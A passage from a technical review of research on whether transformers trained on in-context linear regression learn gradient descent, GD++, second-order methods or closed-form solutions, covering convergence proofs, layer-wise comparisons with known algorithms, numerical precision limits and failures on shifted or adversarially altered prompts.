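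Gatmiry and colleagues prove convergence only for C = I and with u held at zero. The key step is showing that the gradient stays large as long as the loss is large, so gradient flow can't stall at a bad stationary point. In their experiments, models trained with two or five loops kept improving when run for more loops, even on inputs with a different covariance. They leave the benefit of extra loops as an open theoretical question.

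Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, found a serious gap in this result. The theory guarantees only that the final loss is at most about d^(5/2) L 4^L/√n, while a single gradient step achieves a loss of order d²/n. With 10 dimensions, 1,000 examples and two loops, the guarantee is 320, one step gives about 0.11, and always answering zero gives 10. Huang and colleagues therefore call the multi-step solution no better than one step. But they compare a guarantee with an achieved loss, so the looped network may do much better than its guarantee.

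Their own analysis closes most of the gap. If n is larger than roughly dL² log² d, gradient flow reduces the loss to about (L²d log² d/n)^L, which falls rapidly with more loops. A number of loops proportional to log d is then enough to beat a single step by a wide margin. The layer is still restricted, and the proof again assumes C = I.

Huang and colleagues' main theorem concerns chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate results and reads them back. One linear attention layer outputs an estimate of w, adds it to the prompt as a new token and runs again, so each optimization step corresponds to a generated token rather than to a layer. The training targets are the successive iterates of gradient descent, followed by the true w. Trained by gradient flow from a start with most of the weights at zero, the layer learns to reproduce these steps. This is a weaker form of discovery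 than learning from correct answers alone, because the training data contain the algorithm's steps. Huang and colleagues also prove that errors do not build up when the model continues from its own estimates.

### Softmax and layer normalization

*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* proves the earlier example, in which a softmax layer learns normalized gradient descent from a plain gradient descent teacher. The theorem covers binary classification with Gaussian inputs of variance σ² in each direction, labels given by the signs of w·x_i, and n at least of order d². The target is one plain gradient step of size α from a random vector of length 1. Training starts with all weights at zero and converges to a layer that divides the gradient by the loss and uses a step size of about α exp(σ²/2).

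This can happen because, for a random starting vector in many dimensions, the in-context loss is close to the factor exp(σ²/2) on most training prompts. Dividing by the loss and multiplying by this factor therefore nearly cancel, so the layer matches its target closely while running a different algorithm. The difference matters when the layer runs repeatedly, because the plain gradient shrinks as the loss falls, while the normalized step does not.

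The normalized version is the better algorithm for this task. If the trained layer runs L times, the error in the direction of w is at most of order log n/(αL) plus a term of roughly d/n that depends on the number of examples. With plain gradient descent, the part that depends on L would shrink only as log log L/log L. The guarantee for the normalized version extends to a broad class of input distributions, including Gaussian, uniform and Laplace. The theorem covers training one layer and looping it afterwards. In experiments that trained the whole loop from scratch, the weights of a 20-layer model had the predicted pattern, but that case has no proof.

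Layer normalization also affects what a network learns. Wu, Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method*, train a looped linear attention layer to find the principal component of the inputs, the direction in which S = XᵀX is largest. The inputs have length 1, their distribution is unchanged by rotation, and S must not be too close to singular on average. The training loss measures only the distance between the final output and the correct answer. Each layer turns the current vector a into

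(a + ρSa) / ‖a + ρSa‖

The division is the layer normalization, and ρ is the product of two trained numbers. Wu and colleagues prove that ρ grows without limit during training. The first a then becomes negligible, and the update approaches Sa/‖Sa‖, a standard algorithm called the power method. For any finite ρ, the update is a gradient step that increases ½aᵀSa, followed by rescaling to length 1. The power method is therefore the limit of this update as the step size grows without bound.

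Wu and colleagues interpret this as a bias in training towards one of the many algorithms that could solve the task. That somewhat overstates the result, because the chosen starting weights and the rotational symmetry keep all the other entries at zero, so training effectively sets a step size.

Even when Wu and colleagues train a layer without normalization directly on the result of one power step, ρ settles at a finite value and the output still includes the old vector a. If the two largest eigenvalues of S are 2 and 1, each power step halves the error, while this layer with ρ = 1 would reduce it by only a third. The error remaining after ten steps would be about 0.001 of its initial size with power steps and 0.017 with these layers.

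### Training on the next token

Most of these tasks end with a separate query or ask for a single vector, but language models learn by predicting every next token. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyses next-token training on sequences that follow the rule x_(t+1) = Wx_t, with a new matrix W for each sequence. W is diagonal, and its diagonal entries are complex numbers of absolute value 1, so each coordinate rotates at its own speed and keeps its size. The model is one linear attention layer with a causal mask, and each token contains the current vector and the one before it.

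Zheng and colleagues prove that gradient flow from a diagonal initialization converges to a model that performs one step of gradient descent on the least-squares loss for W. The result requires certain averages of products of the coordinates of the starting vector x_1 to be zero. Independent, identically distributed coordinates with mean zero and finite moments satisfy this condition, so Gaussian starting vectors qualify.

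Even then, the learned algorithm may not solve the task. With Gaussian starting vectors, it fails to recover the correct next token even on long sequences, because one gradient step multiplies the prediction for each coordinate by that coordinate's squared size. These sizes vary from sequence to sequence, so no fixed step size can correct for all of them. Solving the least-squares problem exactly would remove this error, which is the idea behind the mesa-layer, a modified form of attention. In ordinary regression, by contrast, one step approaches the right answer as the number of examples grows.

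Zheng and colleagues prove that when x_1 does not satisfy their condition, the trained layer generally does not perform plain gradient descent on this loss unless one imposes extra structure on the weights.

### How far the theorems are from language models

Only the logistic regression theorem keeps the softmax, and none of the models described here has an MLP. Several of the proofs rely on these limits on what the network can compute. For example, one linear attention layer takes a gradient step because that is the best it can compute. A deep network with softmax and MLPs can run many other algorithms, so the same argument would not show that training finds gradient descent in particular.

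The theorems also assume idealized training. They use the exact average loss instead of an average over a finite sample of prompts, and most start from specially chosen weights. The starting weights are probably the less serious problem, since Huang and colleagues found the predicted pattern in small experiments with random starting weights.

Natural text is further from the assumptions of these theorems. The proofs use symmetries of the data to show that most weights stay at zero, which often reduces training to a problem with one or two unknowns. Text lacks these symmetries because rotating the embeddings of a sentence generally produces vectors that don't correspond to any words. The results on skewed inputs and on next-token training also show that the learned algorithm can change with the data, even in a single linear layer. There is therefore little basis for extending the theorems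 to language models without separate evidence.

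## Comparing trained regression models with known algorithms layer by layer

The evidence for deeper and more realistic networks comes from experiments in which researchers train a transformer on regression prompts, run a known algorithm on the same prompts, and check whether the two agree. Akyürek and colleagues, for example, found that trained transformers predict about as well as models fitted by gradient descent. Later experiments also compare the weights and intermediate layers, which can distinguish algorithms that make similar final predictions.

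### One trained attention layer

Von Oswald and colleagues first trained a single head of linear attention. Each prompt had 10 noiseless examples in 10 dimensions, with input coordinates drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and each training step used 2,048 new prompts. They compared the trained head with their hand-built head, which performs gradient descent from zero weights, using the step size that gave the lowest average error.

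The trained layer and gradient descent made nearly the same predictions on 10,000 new prompts. Von Oswald and colleagues also compared the derivative of each prediction with respect to the query. A linear attention layer's prediction is linear in the query, so this derivative is the layer's implicit weight vector. The two methods' implicit weight vectors pointed in almost exactly the same direction.

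Different attention weights could still produce this agreement, so von Oswald and colleagues compared the weights as well. Multiplying W_O W_V by a number and dividing W_KᵀW_Q by the same number doesn't change the layer's output, so they first rescaled the trained matrices to match the hand-built ones. They then averaged the two sets of weights, which is a demanding test because the average of two good solutions is often a bad one. For instance, in the model y = abx, a = b = 1 and a = b = −1 both compute y = x, but their average, a = b = 0, always predicts zero. The averaged attention layer predicted as well as the two originals, and the rescaled matrices looked the same as the hand-built ones.

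In another test, von Oswald and colleagues applied the trained layer to its own output up to 50 times, although they had trained it for only one application. Both the layer and gradient descent quickly diverged, because the step size that works best for a single step can be too large for many. When they multiplied each update by 0.75, both methods reduced the error steadily and at the same rate.

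Together, these tests are strong evidence that training finds the gradient step, because both the weights and the outputs match it. The result also roughly agrees with Mahankali and colleagues' theorem, although their proof assumes Gaussian inputs. The layer needs enough training data to learn this step. A layer trained on only 128 different prompts did not align with gradient descent, while one trained on 8,192 aligned almost perfectly.

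The match is weaker with softmax attention. A single softmax head predicted clearly worse than one gradient step. A second head narrowed the gap considerably. In the trained weights, the unwanted entries in the two heads had opposite signs and nearly cancelled, which is the subtraction that von Oswald and colleagues had proposed for approximating a dot product. Layer normalization also reduced accuracy and agreement.

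Another experiment tested gradient descent on learned features. Each prompt contained 10 points from a sine wave with random amplitude and phase, and the model was an MLP followed by one linear attention layer. Von Oswald and colleagues compared it with the same MLP followed by a hand-built gradient step, training both from the same starting weights. The two models learned almost the same initial curve and changed it almost identically after seeing the examples. This supports their Proposition 2, but only for one attention layer, where a gradient step and kernel smoothing are the same computation.

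### Deeper linear models and GD++

Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a linear attention layer that ran twice with the same weights, and it reached a lower error than two gradient descent steps with a tuned step size. Its predictions were close to those of gradient descent early in training but later diverged.

GD++ accounted for the difference. It also multiplies every input by I − γXᵀX, and tuning γ, its one extra parameter, restored the agreement. Averaging the trained and hand-built weights again left the error unchanged.

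The values of γ in the trained models suggest why training leads to GD++. With 25 examples per prompt, the eigenvalues of XᵀX ranged from 0.097 to 7.7 across 10,000 prompts, and the trained model had γ = 0.099. With this γ, GD++ lowers an eigenvalue of 7.7 to about 0.43, leaves one of 0.097 almost unchanged and keeps everything in between below 1.5. The ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue across all prompts therefore falls from about 80 to about 16. In von Oswald and colleagues' calculations, condition numbers rose sharply once γ passed 0.1, which is just above the trained value.

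To match a five-layer model with separate weights in each layer, GD++ needs a step size and a γ for each layer, or ten numbers. Von Oswald and colleagues tuned these to predict the labels, not to imitate the transformer, so agreement was not guaranteed. GD++ still matched the model's predictions almost perfectly. However, averaging the weights now increased the error for most random seeds, which they suspect is because rescalings in different layers interact in ways their correction misses. The evidence at five layers is therefore mainly that the outputs agree, as any two methods with errors this close to zero would. A 12-layer model with MLPs and four heads per layer also behaved much like 12 steps of GD++.

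### Newton-like progress in a GPT-2-type model

Fu and colleagues studied a model much closer to a language model, with 12 layers, softmax attention, MLPs and a causal mask. They trained it as Garg and colleagues did, on prompts with up to 40 examples in 20 dimensions. To measure the progress made by each layer, they froze the network and trained a new linear readout for each one to turn its residual stream into a prediction.

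They then matched layers to algorithm steps. For each layer, they listed the prediction errors after one example, two examples and so on, and computed the cosine similarity between this list and the errors of a known algorithm after k steps. The k with the highest similarity is the layer's best match. They also compared implicit weights, which they recovered by fitting a linear model to the network's predictions, as Akyürek and colleagues had done. Both measures led to the same conclusion.

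Between layers 3 and 9, each layer made about as much progress as three Newton–Schulz iterations. The last layers matched about 21 iterations, by which point Newton–Schulz had practically reached the least-squares solution. For gradient descent, the matching number of steps grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. These results are hard to reconcile with one plain gradient step per layer. Gradient descent is slow here even with evenly spread inputs, because XᵀX is usually badly conditioned when the number of examples is close to the number of dimensions.

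Fu and colleagues then made the problem harder by stretching the inputs. Half the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix were 100 and half were 1, for a condition number of 100. Gradient descent now took about 2,000 steps to converge, while the transformer still performed like 21 Newton–Schulz iterations. The earlier figure of 460 steps applies when XᵀX itself has a condition number of 100, but with at most 40 examples, XᵀX is usually worse conditioned than the covariance matrix. Because the stretched directions were chosen at random for each prompt, no fixed preconditioner stored in the weights could have solved the problem, and the network had to correct for each prompt's curvature separately.

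For comparison, Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one token at a time with limited memory. Its predictions did not improve from layer to layer, so not every network trained on this task shows that progress. The LSTM also fitted recent examples better than early ones, as gradient descent does when it uses one example at a time.

BFGS, which estimates the curvature from successive gradients, also advanced in proportion to the layer number, so the results are not specific to Newton–Schulz. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method, one that uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. Conjugate gradient and a low-memory version of BFGS, which use less information about the curvature, converged more slowly than the transformer.

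Fu and colleagues also prove that a transformer can run k Newton–Schulz iterations in k + 8 layers, but the trained model can't be using their construction. The construction would need 29 layers for 21 iterations, and the model has 12. It also stores at least two 20-dimensional vectors, or 40 numbers, in each token, whereas trained models with only 32 numbers per token came close to least squares.

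GD++ can be as fast as Newton–Schulz, so the conflict with von Oswald and colleagues is smaller than it first appears. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues, 2024) proves that, with suitable settings, GD++ reaches an error of ε in on the order of log κ + log log(1/ε) steps, the same rate as Newton–Schulz. For example, suppose XᵀX has eigenvalues 1 and 0.5, and each layer sets γ to 1/(3λ), where λ is the current largest eigenvalue. The condition number then falls from 2 to 1.28, 1.04 and 1.001 in three layers. Each layer roughly squares its distance from 1, just as each Newton–Schulz step roughly squares the error. Once the condition number reaches 1, a single gradient step solves the problem.

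GD++ also computes its correction from the inputs in the prompt, so random directions need not make it fail. Fu and colleagues' experiments are therefore evidence against plain gradient descent but not against GD++. Fu and colleagues regard Vladymyrov and colleagues' theorem as support for their claim, because it shows that GD++ is also a second-order method.

### Learning to handle unknown noise

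The amount of noise in real data is usually unknown. Vladymyrov and colleagues trained linear transformers with one to seven layers on prompts of 20 examples in 10 dimensions, each prompt with its own noise level σ. The best ridge penalty depends on σ, which the model had to infer from the examples.

They compared three versions of the model. One had full weight matrices. Another had diagonal matrices, which reduce each layer to four numbers. The most restricted version could only run GD++. They also used three versions of ridge regression as baselines:

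- *Constant* ridge regression used the same noise level for every prompt.
- *Adaptive* ridge regression estimated the noise from the errors of a least-squares fit.
- *Tuned* adaptive ridge regression added a cap and a scaling factor to that estimate, both chosen for the task.

GD++ did only about as well as constant ridge regression. The full and diagonal models did much better when the range of noise levels was wide. When σ started at 0 and the maximum σ was 4 or more, four layers were enough to beat adaptive ridge regression, and models with at least five layers matched or beat the tuned version. Vladymyrov and colleagues also wrote an adaptive method that used gradient descent instead of matrix inversion, and it needed about 100 iterations to match adaptive ridge regression.

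The diagonal model is simple enough to show how this works. Each of its four numbers controls one of the changes in a layer:

| Number | Change in the layer | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| ω_xx | x_i ← x_i + ω_xx XᵀX x_i | Evens out the curvature, as in GD++ |
| ω_yx | y_i ← y_i + ω_yx (Σ_j y_j x_j)·x_i | Takes a gradient step |
| ω_yy | y_i ← y_i (1 + ω_yy Σ_j y_j²) | Rescales the labels and the prediction |
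| ω_xy | x_i ← x_i + ω_xy y_i Σ_j y_j x_j | Adjusts the size of later gradient steps |

GD++ uses only the first two. When the third is negative, it shrinks the prediction more if the labels are large, as they tend to be when there is a lot of noise. Ridge regression also shrinks predictions more when there is more noise. If XᵀX is close to nI, it multiplies the least-squares weights by about n/(n + σ²). With 20 examples, this factor is 0.95 for σ = 1 and 0.69 for σ = 3.

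The fourth number, ω_xy, mixes labels into the inputs. Vladymyrov and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, this multiplies the next gradient step by 1 + ω_xy Σ_i r_i², where r_i is the difference between label i and its least-squares prediction. When ω_xy is negative, noisier prompts get smaller steps. This has much the same effect as stopping gradient descent early, a common way to avoid fitting noise.

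For linear transformers, these results suggest an answer to the question Bai and colleagues left open about mixed noise levels. The model adjusts its steps and the scale of its predictions as it goes, and does not appear to hold out a validation set and choose among several fits. The softmax models Bai and colleagues trained may work differently.

Vladymyrov and colleagues also compare the algorithm to gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. In their equations, a second vector accumulates gradient information and feeds it into the implicit weights in later layers. The comparison is fairly loose, because ordinary momentum uses two fixed numbers, while these equations use matrices that change with the prompt and the layer.

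They prove that every layer of any linear transformer on this task, trained or not, maintains an implicit weight vector w. The query's label slot always contains −w·x_q, and each example's label slot contains ay_i − w·x_i for some number a. The architecture guarantees these implicit weights, so finding them in a model is not evidence that it learned to do regression. How w changes from layer to layer is informative, because it depends on the trained weights.

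### Division by layer normalization

Gradient descent, GD++ and Newton–Schulz all avoid division and approach the answer by repeated multiplication and addition. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, gives weights for a two-layer transformer that divides instead, using an idea from Akyürek and colleagues. With one input variable and an intercept, least squares predicts

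ȳ + (s_xy / s_xx)(x_q − x̄)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the inputs and labels, s_xx is the variance of the inputs and s_xy is their covariance with the labels. Attention can compute the averages and both of these quantities, but dividing by s_xx needs another component.

Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. In Hagiwara's construction, each token has four entries. The second layer computes s_xx for one entry, −s_xx for another, and tiny positive and negative multiples of s_xy(x_i − x̄) for the remaining two. The standard deviation of these four numbers is almost exactly s_xx/√2, so normalization divides the tiny entries by s_xx, up to a constant.

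Hagiwara then trained this architecture ten times on prompts with 50 examples, using the least-squares prediction as the target and a penalty that pushed unnecessary weights towards zero. If a trained model divides in this way, the factor 1/(standard deviation) in its second layer should rise and fall with 1/s_xx from prompt to prompt. The correlation exceeded 0.9 in only two of the ten runs. In the most accurate run it was 0.51, so that model probably used another method.

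A follow-up, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*, masks the query so that it no longer distorts the averages. The correlation again exceeded 0.9 in two of ten runs, this time including the most accurate one. In that run, a formula containing the terms of the closed-form solution reproduced the output almost exactly, with coefficients of 1.000, 1.000 and −1.003, compared with 1, 1 and −1 in the exact solution. The correlation is stronger evidence than this fit because it comes from a quantity inside the network, whereas any accurate model would give similar coefficients, since the training target was the least-squares prediction.

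Both sets of runs indicate that training the same small architecture on the same task can produce different algorithms. According to the follow-up, two layers may also be too few for gradient descent to get close to the answer. Small models may therefore be more likely than deeper ones to learn the closed-form solution.

### A rule extracted from a softmax model

*A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner* (Lutz, Haris and colleagues, 2026) extracted an explicit rule from the trained weights of a softmax model. Their model had up to 30 layers, with one attention head per layer and no MLPs. Each prompt contained 15 noiseless examples in 15 dimensions, and the training loss measured only the error on the query.

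They made one unusual change. Before each layer, the model rotates the examples and the input coordinates at random, and after the layer it rotates the update back. A rotation of this kind leaves the answer to the regression problem unchanged, but it discourages the model from relying on particular coordinates. The trained weights turned out to be very simple. In each layer, the product of the query and key matrices was close to a number γ times the identity on the inputs, and the product of the value and output matrices was close to a number α times the identity. (This γ sets the scale of the attention scores and is not the γ of GD++.)

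With these two numbers, each layer follows an explicit rule. Let G = XXᵀ be the matrix of dot products between examples, and let U be the random rotation of the examples. The layer computes

K = softmax(γUGUᵀ)

T = I + αUᵀKU

and replaces X with TX and y with Ty. Each example thus becomes itself plus a mixture of all the examples, and its label changes in the same way. This resembles adding multiples of one equation to another in school algebra. If y = Xw before the layer, the same w satisfies the new equations.

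To test the rule, Lutz and colleagues replaced the weight matrices in every layer with the two-number version and ran both models on the same prompts with the same rotations. The squared correlation between their predictions was above 0.98. The mean squared error changed by only 0.0064, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. This is stronger evidence than a match with an algorithm chosen in advance, because the rule comes from the trained weights.

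The rule also explains how the layers improve the conditioning of G. The median condition number fell from about 3,000 at the input to below 10 at the best layer, although the training loss did not reward this directly. It sometimes rose again, especially near the final layer, probably because training rewarded only the final prediction. Layers usually lowered the condition number if α and γ had opposite signs and α was between −1 and 1. About 80% of layers met this condition, and the median layer among them lowered the condition number for 95.5% of test prompts.

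Lutz and colleagues compared the model's errors with those of gradient descent and conjugate gradient, giving each method as many iterations as the model had layers. The model's errors followed a different pattern from both. At 30 layers, the errors of separately trained transformers correlated at about 0.8 with one another but at less than 0.5 with those of either method. The comparison did not include Newton–Schulz or GD++, which the earlier experiments suggest are more plausible candidates.

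The rule is closely related to GD++. Without the softmax, K would be γUGUᵀ, the rotations would cancel, and T would be I + αγG. When α and γ have opposite signs, multiplying both X and y by this matrix is exactly a GD++ step with the same step size for inputs and labels. Lutz and colleagues found this sign condition by experiment, but one would also expect it from GD++. The softmax changes the rule because its weights are positive and sum to one, but the rule still seems closer to a softmax variant of GD++ than to an unrelated algorithm.

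The random rotations limit what one can conclude about ordinary transformers. They are part of the model both during and after training, and the extracted rule depends on them. A standard softmax transformer without them might learn a different rule, and its weights would probably be harder to interpret.

Lutz and colleagues also turned the rule into an algorithm called RAPID, which contains no neural network. It improves the conditioning of any symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues, so that conjugate gradient can solve the corresponding equations faster. Each step mixes the coordinates at random and finds the smallest off-diagonal entry in each row. If that entry is in column j, RAPID adds a small fraction of row j to that row, then makes the same change to the columns.

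On four kinds of artificial matrices with 1,024 dimensions and a condition number of 10,000, 500 steps of RAPID reduced the condition number to about 5 or 6. RAPID improved all 31 matrices that Lutz and colleagues took from a public collection of real problems. After 500 steps, conjugate gradient solved these in an average of 41 iterations, down from 266. Lutz and colleagues prove that an idealized version reaches any fixed condition number in an expected number of steps roughly proportional to d log κ, ignoring logarithmic factors in the dimension d. Whether RAPID saves time overall is still unclear, because the preconditioning steps require a lot of computation and Lutz and colleagues have not yet compared total running times.

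## Tests of precision, shifted data and altered examples

Most of the comparisons so far used test prompts that resembled the training prompts, on which many methods give nearly the same answers. An optimization algorithm also has properties that don't depend on a particular data set. On noiseless regression, gradient descent gets closer to the answer with every step until it reaches the limits of the computer's arithmetic. It works on every problem that suits its step size, and its failures on other problems are predictable from the step size and the curvature. A transformer that runs gradient descent should behave the same way.

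Scaling the labels gives a clean test. If every label in a prompt is multiplied by ten, the least-squares prediction also becomes exactly ten times larger. The same is true of gradient descent from zero, GD++ and Newton–Schulz after any number of steps. The squared error grows by a factor of 100, and the error relative to the labels stays the same. This holds even with a badly chosen step size, because XᵀX doesn't contain the labels.

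### Precision and multiplication

In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) trained softmax transformers with up to 64 layers on prompts with 20 noiseless examples in 5 dimensions. At first the error fell faster per layer than gradient descent's error falls per step, much as Fu and colleagues had found. But 64 layers did hardly better than 32, and the squared error levelled off near 10⁻⁸. Gradient descent reaches an error almost a million times lower, about 10⁻¹⁴, which is the limit of 32-bit arithmetic.

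They then tested a 12-layer model on targets ten times larger than in training, without changing the conditioning of the problems. Its squared error rose by a factor of about 10⁸. Scaling alone accounts for a factor of 100, so the model did about a million times worse than a real solver would.

Liu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to multiplication. A gradient step multiplies a label, an example's input and the query, all taken from the prompt. Linear attention computes this product directly, but softmax attention returns a weighted average of the values, with weights between 0 and 1. If all the numbers in the input double, the largest possible average also doubles, whereas a square quadruples, so for large enough inputs the average is too small to equal the square. Liu and colleagues prove that a single softmax head can't compute exact squares for all inputs. Adding layers doesn't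 remove the limit, because the outputs of standard MLPs also don't grow faster than their inputs.

The difference between two softmax heads can approximate a product over a limited range, but their outputs nearly cancel, so rounding errors matter more. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, two-layer transformers learned to copy numbers and compute weighted sums with an error of about 10⁻⁸. On multiplication, even eight-layer transformers only got the error down to 10⁻⁶. Wider layers and more heads helped little.

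Polynomial architectures, which use only addition and multiplication, avoid this limit. Two examples are linear attention and BaseConv. BaseConv computes two linear functions of the input, one of which mixes information along the sequence, and multiplies their outputs entry by entry. With hand-built weights, it ran gradient descent to an error of about 10⁻¹³. But when Liu and colleagues trained it to solve whole regression problems, it did no better than the transformers.

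Liu and colleagues reached much higher precision on an easier task, in which the network received a regression problem and a current guess and had to output only the gradient. They also reduced the random variation between training batches by averaging successive updates and adjusting the learning rate according to how well the batches agreed. Three-layer BaseConv and linear attention models then learned the gradient with an error of about 10⁻¹³. When used repeatedly inside ordinary gradient descent, these models solved the regression problems with an error of about 10⁻¹². The same method could teach BaseConv up to four gradient descent steps at once, but training became unstable beyond that. Layer normalization stabilized training but made the error at least 1,000 times larger.

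BaseConv can represent gradient descent exactly, yet ordinary training still left it with a large error, so the plateau is weaker evidence against gradient descent than it first appears. The height of the plateau also depends on the experiment. Liu, Grogan and colleagues reported one at 10⁻⁵ in *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, an earlier version of this work. A transformer that approximates an iterative method could stop improving because an error of 10⁻⁸ provides almost no training signal.

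The results on larger targets are harder to dismiss, but surprisingly, the linear attention model that had learned the gradient to 10⁻¹³ diverged once the targets were more than about four times their training size. Three layers of linear attention compute a polynomial of degree up to 27, so a likely explanation is that training left tiny high-degree terms that are negligible on ordinary problems but dominate on larger ones. BaseConv, trained on the same task, generalized much better.

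### Coefficients and inputs outside the training range

Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, studied noiseless polynomials of degree 1 to 6 in one variable. They trained 12-layer softmax transformers on inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1, then widened the range of the coefficients. The examples still determined each polynomial uniquely, so least squares remained exact. The transformers' errors rose abruptly. For straight lines, the mean squared errors were:

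| Coefficients at test | Standard transformer | Trained without final normalization | Trained on the range −5 to 5 | Kernel ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.000009 | 0.0000044 | 0.01 | 0.000022 |
| −2 to 2 | 0.04 | 0.025 | 0.01 | 0.000094 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.00021 |
| −5 to 5 | 4.29 | 5.11 | 0.03 | 0.00067 |
| −10 to 10 | 27.06 | 35.98 | 1.61 | 0.0023 |

The last column shows ridge regression on polynomial features as a control. The regression's error grows by a factor of about 100 from top to bottom, as the scaling rule predicts for labels ten times larger. The standard transformer's error grows by a factor of about three million, and at the widest range it is 65% of the error from always answering zero.

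Naim and colleagues also multiplied the labels of ordinary prompts directly, and the transformers' predictions grew much more slowly than the labels. A model trained on inputs from 0 to 1 failed on inputs from −1 to 0, which have the same range of magnitudes, so large numbers are not the only problem.

Naim and colleagues propose two causes. The first is the normalization just before the final readout, which limits the length of the last vector and so caps the size of the prediction, whatever the prompt contains. A standard transformer therefore can't fit even a straight line over an unlimited range. However, the model trained without this normalization collapsed in the same way, so the cap can't be the main reason for the failures in the table.

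The second proposed cause is that attention concentrates on too few tokens. As the query moved out of its training range, the gap between the two highest attention scores widened. The effective number of tokens attended to in the first layer, measured as 1/Σ_j a_j² for attention weights a_j, fell to about 1.8. The evidence that this causes the collapse is fairly weak. Naim and colleagues measured the concentration for unusual queries, whereas the errors in the table come from unusual coefficients. Flattening the attention weights didn't help, even in new models trained with flattened weights. Models with linear attention, which has no softmax to concentrate the weights, also failed.

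Training on a wider range postponed the collapse but made the model about 1,000 times less accurate on the original problems. Dividing each prompt's labels by their typical size, and scaling the prediction back afterwards, similarly helped far outside the training range but raised the error on ordinary prompts to 0.10. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, also reject the view that transformers learn a general least-squares procedure.

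### Altered examples

Another way to compare algorithms is to change a few examples in a prompt so that one algorithm gives a chosen wrong answer, then give the same prompt to another algorithm. Two models that run the same algorithm must give the same wrong answer.

The earlier example had the points (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a query of 3. If the first point's label is changed from 2 to 22, one gradient step with the same step size as before predicts 9, while least squares predicts 18. Whether a model answers 9 or 18 shows which of the two methods it is behaving like.

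Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, used this method on regression in 20 dimensions with 40 examples. They used the theory that one layer of linear attention takes one preconditioned gradient step to derive a formula for the altered example that would make the layer give a chosen wrong answer. The formula worked almost perfectly on trained layers. This strongly supports the theory, because it correctly predicted the layers' behaviour on prompts very different from the training data.

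The same altered prompts also disrupted GPT-2-type models of various depths, but did not make them give the answers the prompts were designed to produce. These models are therefore not taking one gradient step. Few people would expect a deep network to do so, and Fu and colleagues' layer-by-layer comparison had already made it unlikely. Comparing the models with GD++ or Newton–Schulz, stopped after a realistic number of steps, would have been more informative.

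Least squares is a stronger candidate because deep models come close to it on ordinary prompts. Anwar and colleagues altered three inputs at a time and measured how much the transformers' predictions differed from those of least squares. When the prompts were altered to mislead least squares, some transformers gave predictions similar to its own, but others, especially the 16-layer model, did not. The differences were much larger when the prompts were altered to mislead a transformer. The transformers seem to share some weaknesses with least squares and have others of their own.

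Anwar and colleagues also compared transformers that differed only in their random starting weights. Among models with three or six layers, a prompt altered to mislead one usually misled the others in the same way. This happened less often as the models got larger, although all of them were accurate on ordinary prompts. Larger models may therefore learn different algorithms from the same data. But as Anwar and colleagues point out, they may instead implement the same algorithm in different ways, and the test can't distinguish these possibilities. The altered examples can be far from anything in the training data, so the models may differ only in how their approximations fail on them.

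Training on altered prompts made the models much more resistant to them. Models that saw three altered examples per prompt in training could often withstand seven. Least squares has no such resistance, because a large enough change to one label can usually move its prediction anywhere. The method a transformer learns for the same kind of regression problem therefore depends on the prompts it is trained on.

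### How a tuned solver would fail

Some of these failures would also occur in a network that actually runs gradient descent, because training fixes the step size and preconditioner to suit the training data. Gatmiry and colleagues prove that their looped linear transformer still converges on new data if the curvature in every direction is between ζ and 2 − ζ times its value in training, for some ζ between 0 and 1. The squared error then shrinks roughly as (1 − ζ)^(2L) with L loops. Outside this range, the error can grow. If the curvature in some direction is three times its training value, each step doubles the error there, and after ten loops it is 1,024 times larger.

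An abrupt collapse alone is therefore not evidence against gradient descent, although Naim and colleagues treat it as such. Networks with separate weights in each layer can be even more fragile, because each layer can have its own step size. Suppose the training inputs have variance 1 or 3. With many examples, a step of size 1 followed by a step of size 1/3 solves both cases exactly. The same two steps leave a third of the error at variance 2 and increase the error by a factor of 2.7 at variance 5. *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) proves that transformers with separate weights can fail after a shift in the data that is exponentially small in the number of layers. It also proves that looped transformers are more robust, under mild assumptions.

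More loops in training can also make the learned solver more general. In *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse a restricted linear attention layer that runs k times, in the limit of infinitely many examples. They train it on inputs with one of two variances. For every even k, the best weights solve the training problems perfectly, but the error at other variances falls as k grows, so training accuracy does not show how general the solver is. The weights also approach those of plain gradient descent as k grows. With training variances of 1 and 3, their formula gives the error at variance 2, as a percentage of the error from always answering zero, as 11% for k = 2, 0.4% for k = 4 and 0.002% for k = 8.

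These theorems concern linear attention. In experiments with less simplified models, *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports that looping favoured simpler solutions over the true algorithm, which could hurt accuracy when the inputs were scaled up.

A poorly tuned step size can't explain the failures on larger labels, but two other explanations are compatible with an iterative algorithm. One is that the algorithm uses the size of the labels. The linear transformers that Vladymyrov and colleagues trained on noisy data multiply the labels in each layer by 1 + ω_yy Σ_j y_j². If ω_yy is −0.01 and the squared labels sum to 20, this factor is 0.8. With labels ten times larger, it is −19 and the computation breaks down, even though its steps are known exactly. A model trained on noiseless data benefits less from such a rule, so this is probably not the whole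 explanation for the results of Liu and colleagues or Naim and colleagues.

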